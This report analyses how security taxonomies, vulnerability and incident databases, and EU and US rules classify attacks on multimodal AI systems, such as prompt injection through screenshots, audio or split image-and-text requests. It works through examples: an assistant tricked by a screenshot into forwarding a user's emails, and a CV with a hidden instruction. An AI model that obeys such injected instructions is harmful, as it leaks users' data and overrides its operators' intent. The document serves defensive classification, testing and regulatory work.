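| Mechanism | Readable instruction, altered signal, divided meaning, disguised request, planted trigger, ordinary use | Divided meaning | Altered signal | Ordinary use |
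| Property violated | Availability, integrity, privacy of the system's data, restriction on use, none | Restriction on use | Integrity | None |
| Harm | Injury, financial loss, loss of privacy, humiliation, false belief, none known | None known, or injury if someone uses the answer | Financial loss | Loss of privacy |

A taxonomy has to allow more than one value for modality. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security, gives each attack every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. But without a further rule, almost every attack through a picture would count as both text and image, since the user nearly always types something too.

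Analysts could therefore tick the smallest set of inputs a checker would need to catch the problem. A checker can spot a command in a screenshot from the picture alone, so the analyst ticks only "image". The photograph of the bomb and the typed question are dangerous only together, so the analyst ticks both. An engineer who reads "text and image" and "divided meaning" knows that the system needs a check that examines the text and image together.

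The record would also work if the user were a worried parent who phrased the question badly, a case outside NIST's scope. Its first four entries would be the same, so an engineer searching for failures of joint checking would find both cases.

The five fields don't describe every failure well. When GPT-4o imitated a user's voice, the problem was in the audio it produced. A database that covers such cases would need another field for the output's modality.

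### What the extra fields cost

With the 15 combinations of four input modalities and the other values in the table, the number of possible records is

$$15 \times 4 \times 6 \times 5 \times 6 = 10{,}800.$$

Analysts would have to learn only the fields' 25 values (4 + 4 + 6 + 5 + 6), not 10,800 categories. Finding trends would be difficult, however. Even if a database used only modality and mechanism, there would be 90 combinations, and Huwyler's 133 incidents would average fewer than two in each. A rise from one case to three might be due to chance.

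More fields also give analysts more chances to disagree. If two analysts agree on each field 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will match on all five only

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

of the time. Difficult cases are probably difficult in several fields at once, which would make complete matches somewhat more common. Partial agreement is useful too, because two analysts who disagree about the harm can still agree on the mechanism and therefore on the repair.

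Truong-Le and colleagues measured agreement between two coders. On the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified, the coders chose the same main class 79% of the time (kappa 0.75). They agreed much less on some other fields, such as the part of the system where a safeguard acts (41%, kappa 0.37). The published figures don't include agreement on the delivery channel, the field most like modality.

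The coders also disagreed about what to count. Between them they identified 367 attack records before resolving their differences, but only 164 appeared in both lists. A multimodal database would have the same problem. If a screenshot makes an assistant forward a user's emails and save the command for later, one analyst might record a single attack and another might record two. Adding fields won't help unless the publisher also defines what counts as one case.

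### A new category, a new field or no change

Leaving a taxonomy unchanged keeps old and new records comparable. This suits a scheme whose purpose doesn't depend on modality, such as OWASP's list of ten priorities. It suits NIST's numbered attacks and ATLAS less well, because people use them to look up defences and label individual cases.

A new category is easy to explain and search for, but a broad one may end up containing mostly one kind of attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks from 932 papers into a grid of four targets and six techniques. One technique, "Cross-Modal", covers attacks that get around safeguards designed only for text. It contains 61 of the taxonomy's 507 entries, and 53 of those are ways to bypass safety rules.

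In that taxonomy, a single entry for adversarial changes to images covers 126 distinct attacks, and Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting it. An engineer would learn little more from a label that broad than from "prompt injection". The categories also overlap. A command in a picture on a web page could count as Cross-Modal or Indirect Injection, two of the six techniques. When the researchers had a second AI model reclassify 200 attacks, it chose the same target for 94.5% of them but the same cell of the grid for only 80.5%, and most of the disagreements were about the technique.

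A narrow category works better if it describes a mechanism that needs its own fix. Cisco's Fusion Payload Split is a better example of this than its Multi-Modal Injection and Manipulation, because it suggests a specific fix, which is to check the inputs together. Multi-Modal Injection and Manipulation groups attacks that variously need a text reader, a robust encoder or a way to separate voices.

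Adding a field for modality would help more and disrupt less. If NIST or ATLAS added the field to its existing labels, the number of separated pairs among the seven cases would rise from 15 to all 19. This result somewhat overstates the field's value, since the four pairs that the existing labels don't separate differ only in how the request arrives. Adding the field to OWASP's single label for prompt injection would raise the count from 0 to 14.

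A second new field, for mechanism, would distinguish a command printed in a picture from one hidden in a pixel pattern, which modality alone would not. NIST wouldn't need to add all five fields, because its goals already show which property was violated and its numbers for direct and indirect prompting already cover much of the delivery route.

If NIST and ATLAS added a modality field, they could do without a special category for divided requests. An analyst who followed the rule about the smallest set of inputs would tick both "text" and "image" only when the danger lay in the combination. The field would be blank in old records, but their labels would keep their meaning and yearly totals would remain comparable. If a publisher can't add a field, a narrow category for divided requests is the next best choice.

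Companies can add the modality to existing taxonomy labels without waiting for the publishers to do it. For example, a tester can write "LLM01, audio" in a report so that the engineer who reads it knows not to start with the image filter.

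## How do taxonomic gaps affect incident and vulnerability reports?

A tester can write "LLM01, audio" in a company's own report, but neither the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities nor the AI Incident Database has a dedicated field for modality. If an attack came through a picture or a recording, that fact may appear only in the description. This makes such attacks hard to count, which matters more now that OWASP uses incident counts to help rank risks.

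### What the voluntary channels record

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives publicly disclosed software flaws unique numbers so that everyone can tell which flaw they are discussing. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe the program as a voluntary, international effort. Authorised organisations, often the makers of the affected products, assign the numbers. A record usually names the product and describes the flaw, and may include a severity score and a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities.

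The AI Incident Database collects reports, many of them news articles, about events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a snapshot of the database with 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports. Researchers have added several taxonomies to the database, some classifying incidents by cause and others by harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), nobody has applied any of them to the full database. Even a taxonomy with a good field for modality would therefore give only a partial count of incidents by modality.

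MITRE also runs an AI incident sharing scheme. Companies submit incidents in confidence, and MITRE passes anonymised versions to other contributors. Companies may disclose more this way, but outsiders can't check how many of the incidents involved images or sound.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is a template for reports rather than a database. It has 29 criteria, most of them optional, under eight headings that include harm, economic context, data and input, and the system's task and output. Reporting through all these channels is voluntary, unlike the reporting that some laws require.

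### Two weakness classes for one picture

In April 2026 MITRE added a page to CWE, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, that gathers the entries most relevant to AI. It lists 17 of CWE's 944 weaknesses, and only four of the 17 are specific to AI. Two of those four matter most for attacks through pictures and sound.

MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers prompt injection. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE describes the malicious input as plain language, special characters or tags, and both worked examples use typed text. One recommended defence, keeping "dangerous characters" out of the input, doesn't work for photographs, but the advice to treat user-controlled input as untrusted applies to any format.

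MITRE's *CWE-1039*, from 2018, covers adversarial inputs. It applies when someone alters complex data, such as images or audio, so that a product meant to recognise it detects the wrong thing. Its suggested defences include adversarial training and checking one model's answer against another's.

These two entries, if used carefully, could separate some attacks that OWASP puts under one label. A screenshot with a printed command would go under CWE-1427 because the model reads the words correctly but wrongly follows them. The doctored photograph of a fake watch would go under CWE-1039 because the model misidentifies the watch.

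MITRE's wording makes that distinction less clear. Its entry on adversarial inputs also lists chatbots and generative AI as affected technologies, and gives complex jailbreak prompts, which MITRE calls prompt injection, as an example. In its entry on prompt injection, MITRE warns that indirect injection and jailbreaks may need a different CWE, but doesn't name one. An analyst with the screenshot can therefore choose between the prompt injection entry, which describes the mechanism but may exclude commands from strangers, and the adversarial inputs entry, which mentions images but describes a different failure.

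A third entry, CWE-1426, covers products that don't check a model's output against their own policies. It fits the photograph of a bomb with the question "How do I make this?" reasonably well. An engineer following the entry would add an output filter, which might well catch the dangerous answer, but the entry wouldn't reveal that the model had failed to assess the picture and the question together.

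MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them. This problem is harder to avoid for CWE than for OWASP or ATLAS, because a CWE number should identify the mistake in the product, while researchers have mostly studied what attackers do.

### One screenshot, three records

Suppose an assistant follows an instruction in a screenshot to forward the user's emails, a customer loses confidential messages, and the assistant's developer later fixes the problem.

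Before a problem gets a CVE number, someone has to decide whether it qualifies. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems, including prompt injection, should get one. The working group that wrote it emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further, arguing that the models should not get CVEs.

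In NVIDIA's view, the email assistant can have a CVE because its maker let it send messages without asking the user, but the fake watch case probably doesn't qualify because the only fault is that the model misinterprets the photograph. Attacks that depend on misperception may therefore be less likely to be catalogued than attacks that end in an unauthorised action, regardless of the damage they do.

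Even if the email assistant gets a CVE, the record will contain little information about the picture. GCVE, a public database of vulnerability records, has an example that GitLab supplied and last updated in October 2026. GitLab classified the vulnerability as CWE-1427 and rated its severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to the rating, an attacker needs network access, low privileges and some action by a user, and could seriously damage confidentiality and integrity.

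The "attack vector" field in CVSS records how an attacker reaches the product, such as over a network or by touching the device, but not the modality of what the attacker sends. GitLab's values produce a score of 7.3 out of 10, which would be the same whether a command was typed or photographed.

The AI Incident Database would better record who was involved, since an entry could name the company and the customer who lost the emails, and link to the news coverage. But the entry depends on what journalists wrote. If an article mentions only "hidden instructions on a web page", a reader can't tell whether the assistant read the page's text or a picture of it.

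The count could also differ between databases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* asks whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. If the same screenshot deceived 50 customers' assistants, the CVE catalogue would list one flaw, while an incident database might list one incident or 50.

| Channel | What it would probably keep | What it could easily lose |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record | The product, the severity, the CWE number | The picture, the victims, the number of times it happened |
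| AI Incident Database | The company, the victim, the date, the news coverage | The difference between text and a picture of text |
| OECD framework | The harm, the people affected, the system's task | The steps from the picture to the sent emails |

The OECD's framework would give policymakers the fullest account of the harm. A reporter could mention the picture under "data and input", but none of the eight headings is devoted to how an attack worked.

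A good description could preserve the missing detail in any of these channels, but it wouldn't make the detail easy to find. Searching a vulnerability database for "image" also returns flaws in photo software and in container images, which are packaged programs rather than pictures.

There is a reasonable case for leaving CVE records alone. At a forum in July 2026, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026), Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security pointed out that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. Other participants said workloads were already hard to sustain as AI tools produced more reports, including duplicates and false alarms. A compulsory new field would add to that work. But Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys wanted CVE information to include more about how weaknesses combine into an attack. An optional field for modality would be a modest step in that direction, and it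 could be left blank for most conventional flaws.

### What OWASP's 7,714 incidents measure

OWASP could classify 6,639 (86%) of the 7,714 incidents behind its 2026 list. That percentage measures the quality of the reports, not the share of incidents that OWASP's categories cover. A clear report counts as classified even if it fits none of the ten risks, while a familiar attack can go unclassified because its report is vague.

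Lambros and Wilson (2026) describe the data in more detail in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both help lead the OWASP list, though their analysis is not an official OWASP release. Three language models sorted each incident into one of 20 candidate entries or marked it as out of scope, as they did with 2,394 incidents. The 4,245 incidents that received a category make up 55% of the original collection.

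The 55% figure also doesn't measure the list's coverage, because many of the excluded incidents involved facial recognition, hiring software or other systems that the list was never meant to cover. A fair test would take only incidents involving an application built on a language model and count how many fit no entry.

OWASP's data also come mostly from databases of software flaws. Of the 6,639 classified incidents, 6,297 (95%) came from CVE, GitHub's security advisories and a similar database for open-source software. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of harms and controversies involving AI. Cases like the sexualised pictures that people made with Grok would normally appear in AIAAIC. The data therefore probably under-represent malicious use, which Li and colleagues found to be the most frequent failure in systems that produce images, audio or video.

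One of the 20 candidates, Cross-Modal Safety Bypass, covered attacks through images, video or audio. OWASP eventually merged it into a broader entry. Lambros and Wilson estimate that only 44% of the incidents given this label belonged in the category.

A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits three taxonomy entries, Cross-Modal Safety Bypass, Misinformation and Weaponized LLM Abuse. These describe the video's format, content and purpose respectively, so an analyst who may choose only one has to discard two correct answers. With a separate field for modality, the analyst could record "video" without giving up either of the other two entries.

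Some of the 863 incidents under Weaponized LLM Abuse are probably misclassified. Lambros and Wilson attribute the count to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. But even if every AIAAIC incident had that label, at least 521 of the 863 would have to come from the vulnerability databases, which mostly describe bugs.

### Is prompt injection well defended or badly recorded?

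Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by raw incident data alone. Lambros and Wilson ranked it 12th of the 20 candidate risks after correcting for classification errors.

That position is very uncertain. Only about 29 people answered the survey, and the 90% interval runs from 4th to 18th, so a place near the top is possible. Cross-Modal Safety Bypass was also counted separately in that ranking, although the published list treats cross-modal attacks as prompt injection.

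OWASP attributes the low count to companies' defences. Another possibility is that the attacks succeed but databases designed for software flaws miss them or file them under something else. Both can produce the same count:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{attempts} \times \text{share that succeed} \times \text{share of successes recorded}.$$

If 0.1% of 10,000 attempted attacks succeed and half of the successes are recorded, the database gains five incidents from ten successful attacks. It also gains five if 5% succeed and only 1% of the successes are recorded, even though 500 attacks succeeded.

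Some evidence suggests that how vulnerability reports are filed affects how easily they can be studied. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 GitHub security advisories that mention language models or related software. The advisories have no field that shows whether a language model was involved, so the researchers searched for keywords, then reviewed all 133 affected software packages by hand and found that 33 had no real connection to language models.

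The researchers then took a random sample of 100 advisories about the relevant packages and labelled them with OWASP's 2025 categories. Prompt injection applied to 18, making it the third most common category, after Supply Chain (44) and Excessive Agency (20). This is much higher than 12th, even though OWASP's data also came partly from GitHub's advisories.

The labelling rules may explain part of the difference. Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels for each advisory, while the models in OWASP's analysis could assign only one. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, at least 13 also had the label Improper Output Handling, Excessive Agency or both. A single-label rule could have put many of those 13 in another category. The comparison isn't exact, because Shifat and colleagues looked at fewer advisories and excluded unrelated software, but it shows how single-label totals can understate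 an attack that appears in many reports.

Prompt injection is even harder to find by CWE number. The numbers that appeared most often with it were CWE-77, for command injection (five advisories), and CWE-79, for malicious scripts in web pages (four). CWE-1427, the entry written for prompt injection, isn't among the pairings that occurred at least four times, so at most three of the 18 advisories had it. Anyone who counted prompt injections by searching for CWE-1427 would have missed at least 15. The older numbers aren't wrong, because if a prompt makes an assistant run a harmful command, the software has failed to control that command.

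OWASP's explanation is consistent with this evidence, but OWASP shouldn't treat the low count as a sign that defences work until it has ruled out poor recording.

Companies' own logs would provide the most useful data. Researchers would need to count attempted and successful injections, then trace which successes reached a public database and under what label. If few attempts succeeded, OWASP would be right, but if many succeeded and didn't appear in the public record, the databases would be the problem.

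Comparing modalities could provide a second test of the defence explanation. If injection through images, audio and video is mostly undefended, as Invicti believes, attacks through those formats should succeed more often than typed ones. If the defence explanation is right, they should also produce more public records per attempt. This is hard to check today because the records don't include each attack's format.

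### Incidents that OWASP selects by hand

OWASP also publishes round-ups of notable incidents, with more detail on each case. In its round-up for the second quarter of 2025, OWASP (2025) set out to give each incident's impact, a breakdown of the attack, the relevant Top 10 entries and possible defences. One case was a scam that used a deepfake voice against banking systems. An engineer could learn from such an account that the attack used sound, which the label "Misinformation" or "Prompt Injection" alone would not show.

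OWASP (2026) states that its incident round-up for the first quarter of 2026, which covers 1 January to 11 April, isn't meant to be exhaustive. Claw Times, a small news site, counts eight incidents in it, each matched to both the LLM list and the agentic list. In one, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate their work in a breach of Mexican government agencies. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the breach exposed about 150 gigabytes of data.

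The Mexican case shows why an important AI incident may have no CVE that reflects the AI's part in it. The attackers may have exploited ordinary flaws in the agencies' software, and those flaws could have CVE numbers. But their use of Claude was misuse of a working product, not a flaw in the agencies' software. In its summary of the round-up for the third quarter of 2026, OWASP promises CVE references only "where available".

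Because the round-ups' editors choose which incidents to include, the share with a CVE can't be used to estimate how often AI incidents in general get one. The round-ups are more useful for examples than for statistics, and they aren't enough to determine whether prompt injection is under-recorded.

### Do people and models choose the same labels?

Better databases would help less if two analysts gave the same incident different labels. Several studies have measured agreement, and the results vary widely.

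Shifat and colleagues had two people label the 100 advisories separately before discussing them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, which is good for a scheme with overlapping categories. Gwet's AC1, which rare labels distort less, was 0.95. Security advisories are fairly technical and consistent, so their labels may be easier to agree on than those for news reports about harm.

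Agreement was much lower in OWASP's data. One reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents without seeing the models' answers, and disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the models' votes, the reviewer chose final labels, which differed from the consensus in 553 cases (46%).

So after seeing the votes, the reviewer switched to the models' answer in a net of roughly 350 cases. The votes may have alerted the reviewer to missed details, or the reviewer may have deferred to the models. Lambros and Wilson attribute the disagreements to ambiguous categories. They also acknowledge that a single reviewer can't show how well people agree with each other, and that the reviewer was one of the project's authors.

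A smaller check was also discouraging. When they reclassified 46 incidents that another OWASP team had collected, only 26% of the labels matched.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with three or four human raters on injuries involving autonomous vehicles and incidents involving chatbots. In one case the model and a human agreed perfectly, but the researchers didn't rely on that result because the rater might have seen the model's answers. They ran only one model, and only once, so they couldn't tell whether it would give the same answers again.

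*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) asked two people and a language model to label how organisations had responded to AI incidents in 300 records. Each record could have up to five labels, so the study measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two raters shared by the number either had used. The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. This suggests that a model can be a useful extra rater, but not that its labels are correct, since all three raters could misread a vague report in the same way.

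The highest agreement came from a much narrower task. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 service outages into four root causes, such as infrastructure and operational failures. The researchers tested a rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, rewrote the unclear rules, and later had 31 incidents labelled again. Kappa was 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00). The engineers had only four categories and could draw on production incidents, while a database volunteer may have only a news story.

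None of these studies measured agreement on modality. In principle, modality should be easier to agree on than intent or harm, because analysts can often see whether an attacker used a photograph or a recording. They would still need a rule for whether a screenshot of text counts as an image or as text.

Researchers could start without waiting for a new field, because Lambros and Wilson have published the text of 6,142 incidents from OWASP's data. Two analysts could mark the input modality of each incident in a sample and compare their answers. They should also mark the reports that don't mention a modality, because a large share of those would mean that the detail was already missing before anyone chose a category.

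## What do the gaps mean for compliance and regulation?

A taxonomy that doesn't record modality can do more harm in a contract than in a database. If a buyer or auditor requires tests for a category such as "prompt injection", the supplier can meet the requirement without testing with any images or recordings. Duties to report incidents depend less on these categories, because most such duties are triggered by the harm an incident causes.

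### How a voluntary list becomes a requirement

The OWASP, MITRE and NIST taxonomies are voluntary, but a customer can require a supplier by contract to test its product against the OWASP Top 10. An auditor will then look for evidence on each entry.

*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a reference page on the AI Era website, points out that the OWASP entries describe risks, so an organisation can't derive a test plan directly from them. Someone at the supplier or the testing firm has to write the plan and decide whether "prompt injection" means typed text, photographs or both.

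Crosswalks between schemes can hide gaps in testing. Cisco's framework has separate entries for commands in images and commands in audio, but both correspond to OWASP's single entry for prompt injection. A supplier that had tested only for commands in images could therefore use a crosswalk to claim that it had covered the OWASP entry.

European law will soon make some of these contracts compulsory. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies many of its duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider will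 receive. Either side can be fined for breaking this rule, which exempts most free and open-source components. The parties will need words for what the supplier must disclose, and published taxonomies are an obvious source.

A harmonised standard is a voluntary document with added legal weight. The European Commission requests such standards to support a particular law. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, organisations that follow them can presume that their systems meet the AI Act's requirements, but only once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show for itself that its system meets the requirements, so most companies will probably test whatever the standard specifies.

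### Passing a prompt injection test on text alone

Suppose an insurer buys an assistant that accepts typed questions, photographs of damage and voice messages. The contract requires it to "pass a test for prompt injection (LLM01)". A testing firm types 300 injections, the assistant resists them all, and the firm reports a pass. An auditor would find that the report meets the contract, even though the firm tested no injections in photographs or voice messages.

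The result is good evidence about typed injections. If the 300 attempts were a random sample of what attackers would type, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate would be about 1%.

The test provides no such limit for photographs or voice messages. If a share $w_m$ of attacks comes through modality $m$, and a share $r_m$ of those succeeds, the overall success rate is

$$R = \sum_m w_m r_m.$$

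Suppose 80% of attacks are typed and 20% use photographs. Even if at most 1% of typed attacks succeed, the overall success rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%.

An average attack success rate may also understate the danger, because attackers can choose the modality. Someone who finds that the assistant ignores typed commands can print the same command on a photograph of a dented car. The insurer should therefore care most about the highest success rate for any single modality.

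The insurer could argue that the testing firm did the job badly, since OWASP's 2026 definition of prompt injection includes images, audio and video. That might help in a dispute, but by then someone may already have exploited the gap. A clearer contract would require the testers to try every kind of input the product accepts and to report the results for each kind separately.

Three modalities have seven possible combinations, and a small supplier could reasonably object to the cost of testing them all. It could still test text, images and audio separately and add one set of requests split between them. Even a report labelled "text only" would be an improvement, because the insurer would know that images and audio hadn't been tested.

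### When LLM06 changed its meaning

A contract can also go wrong when a code it cites changes meaning. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in OWASP's 2025 list but, as Invicti notes, means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 list. Only LLM01 and LLM02 kept their places.

| Code | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
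| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

To stop its assistant from sending emails without permission, a bank could sign a contract in June 2026 requiring its supplier to fix all "LLM06" findings. A tester using the list current in December, where LLM06 refers to a different risk, would instead check whether someone can run up the bank's bill by submitting hours of video. The assistant could pass that test and still forward a customer's emails if a screenshot contains instructions to do so.

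OWASP's full codes avoid this confusion because they include the year, as in "LLM06:2025". The AI Era page describes a security maturity model that uses these dated codes, so its crosswalk is still correct for the 2025 edition. But people drop the year in spreadsheets and conversation. A company with a 2026 test report also has to translate the codes before it can use that crosswalk.

A contract that names the 2025 edition keeps the older definition of prompt injection, which is less explicit about audio. Citing "the latest edition" instead brings in the broader definition, but it also changes the meaning of eight codes without the parties signing an amendment. It is safest to write the name, code and year together, and to decide separately which modalities the tests must cover.

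The renumbering happens because OWASP uses an entry's rank as its identifier. This suits a list of priorities, which should change when the priorities change, but it makes the code alone a poor reference for contracts, which can last for years.

### Do the main security standards require tests by modality?

Three documents could turn broad security advice into more specific requirements. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

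| Document | Status | Tests by modality? |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223, a baseline for AI security | Final European standard | Not required |
| prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act | Draft, with publication forecast for 12 January 2027 | None in its scope or testing headings |
| NIST's control overlays for AI systems | In development | No requirement so far |

ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The ETSI standard doesn't appear to create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, since the Estonian standards body EVS lists no EU directive or regulation connected with it.

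The ETSI standard requires developers to test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment before release. Organisations that deploy these systems must test them too, and the standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It doesn't divide this testing by modality. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but its numbered provisions don't.

One provision does address multimodal models. Developers must manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need, and ETSI gives the example of a multimodal model in a product that uses only one modality. A company that runs a text-only help desk on such a model could comply by blocking image uploads. This sensibly closes a route for attackers with little downside, but it doesn't help the insurer whose customers need to send photographs.

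ETSI's general wording has the advantage that a strict auditor can apply it to any modality. ETSI requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and defines an adversarial attack as one that uses specially crafted inputs to cause errors or unintended outcomes. That definition clearly covers a doctored photograph, so an auditor could refuse to accept text-only evidence for the insurer's assistant. But a less careful auditor could accept it, and nothing in the testing provisions would show that this was a mistake.

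ETSI also refers readers to the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy, and under ETSI's rules a dated reference covers only the cited version. NIST added its index of numbered attacks in 2025, so a reader who follows the reference won't find the index. Because the reference is optional, the mismatch affects the guidance a company reads but not its compliance.

CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards organisations, are writing the standard that supports the AI Act's cybersecurity rules, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, took public comments on the draft until 15 July 2026. The standards seller iTeh lists it as not yet harmonised.

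The headings in prEN 18282 sort tests by type of attack: poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality, and exploitation of the model or algorithm. Another heading covers "composite and red-team testing", which might include requests split between a picture and text. No heading mentions a modality. The detailed clauses may require more than the headings show, but a provider is less likely to overlook a kind of test that has its own heading.

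A request to add separate image and audio tests to prEN 18282 could arrive too late for the first edition. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described an exceptional procedure in which a draft approved at the comment stage can skip the formal vote. If CEN and CENELEC use this procedure for prEN 18282, comments would wait for the next version. The trade-off is understandable because the EU blames late standards for part of the burden on companies, but companies will build their testing around the first edition.

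NIST's overlays are further behind. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a set of security controls that an organisation has adapted for a particular purpose. The controls start from SP 800-53, the catalogue US federal agencies choose from. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, proposes five use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers' own security. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.

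The only overlay text on that page is an annotated outline on predictive AI from January 2026. Tests for each modality would fit well in an overlay for the generative assistant use case, but NIST hasn't published one. Organisations will be able to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like, so an overlay would be binding only if an agency or a customer required it. NIST also plans to draw on its 2025 taxonomy. If it copies the attack numbers without adding a field for modality, the overlays will have the same gap.

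### Does Article 15(5) cover an injected instruction?

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must include measures against five things:

- data poisoning, which means manipulating the training data
- model poisoning, which means manipulating pre-trained components
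- adversarial examples or model evasion, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause a mistake
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The list in Article 15(5) doesn't include prompt injection. The amendments left the provision unchanged but delayed its application until 2 December 2027 for systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

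The CV with a hidden sentence is a good test case because software that screens applicants is high-risk. The applicant is a third party who changes the system's output by exploiting its failure to separate instructions from data. The general duty therefore covers the attack, whether the sentence is typed or appears on a scanned page.

It is less clear which of the five named items applies. Approving a weak applicant is a mistake, so the hidden sentence could count as an input designed to cause one. But the terms "adversarial examples" and "evasion" come from research on inputs that a model misreads, and here the model reads the sentence correctly. The list isn't exhaustive, so the law can cover the CV even if none of the five items fits. The uncertainty could still affect testing if a provider treats the list as a checklist.

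The draft standard largely resolves the problem. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which poorly describes an added sentence, but it defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. Its definition of indirect injection isn't limited to text, so it covers injection through a scanned CV. The draft also has a clause on threats to generative models, though only about a page long.

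CEN and CENELEC define model evasion as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The sentence hidden in the CV does this, so the definition overlaps with injection. Two assessors could therefore file the same CV under different clauses and look for different defences.

Article 15(5) fits a request divided between an image and text less well. Suppose a school uses a tutoring system to assess pupils and steer their learning, which is a high-risk purpose. A pupil uploads a photograph of a bomb and asks, "How do I make this?" The pupil is a legitimate user, so "unauthorised third party" describes them poorly. Nobody has altered the photograph or the question, so there is no small perturbation either.

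Two other parts of the draft might cover the divided request. An "attack" includes an attempt to make unauthorised use of an asset, which could describe asking a school tutor for bomb instructions. If the question also counts as a crafted instruction, the case becomes direct prompt injection. "Model flaws" is a simpler match, since a model that can't judge a photograph and a question together has a flaw. But that label is so broad that a provider wouldn't learn from it to test the two inputs together. And if the pupil asked innocently, it would be hard to call the question an attack. Article 15(5) therefore clearly covers the injected instruction, but whether it covers the divided request is arguable.

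Most ordinary chatbots aren't high-risk systems, so Article 15 wouldn't apply if the same pupil used one at home. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to carry out adversarial testing to find and reduce that risk. That testing could cover divided requests, but only if the danger is large enough to count as systemic.

A provider may also be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The amended Article 42(3) of the AI Act allows this if the system meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. One condition is that the manufacturer demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the provider still has to work out which modalities to test.

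The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the modality of their models' inputs and outputs, for example text or images. This gives regulators a list of what a model accepts, but the Act doesn't set out a test plan based on that list.

The amendments also add an annex of codes for the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems. Machine learning other than generative and general-purpose AI has separate codes for structured data, audio and other signals, text, and images and video, but generative AI has a single code. A body could therefore be designated for generative systems based on its experience with text, and then assess a system that processes and generates speech. The Commission has the power to amend the codes, so it could divide generative AI the same way without a new law.

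### When a company must report an incident

The main AI laws define reportable incidents mostly by their consequences. The table compares five sets of rules.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident", as Article 3(49) defines it | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
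| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Companies that signed its safety chapter | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
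| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, much as in California | 72 hours |

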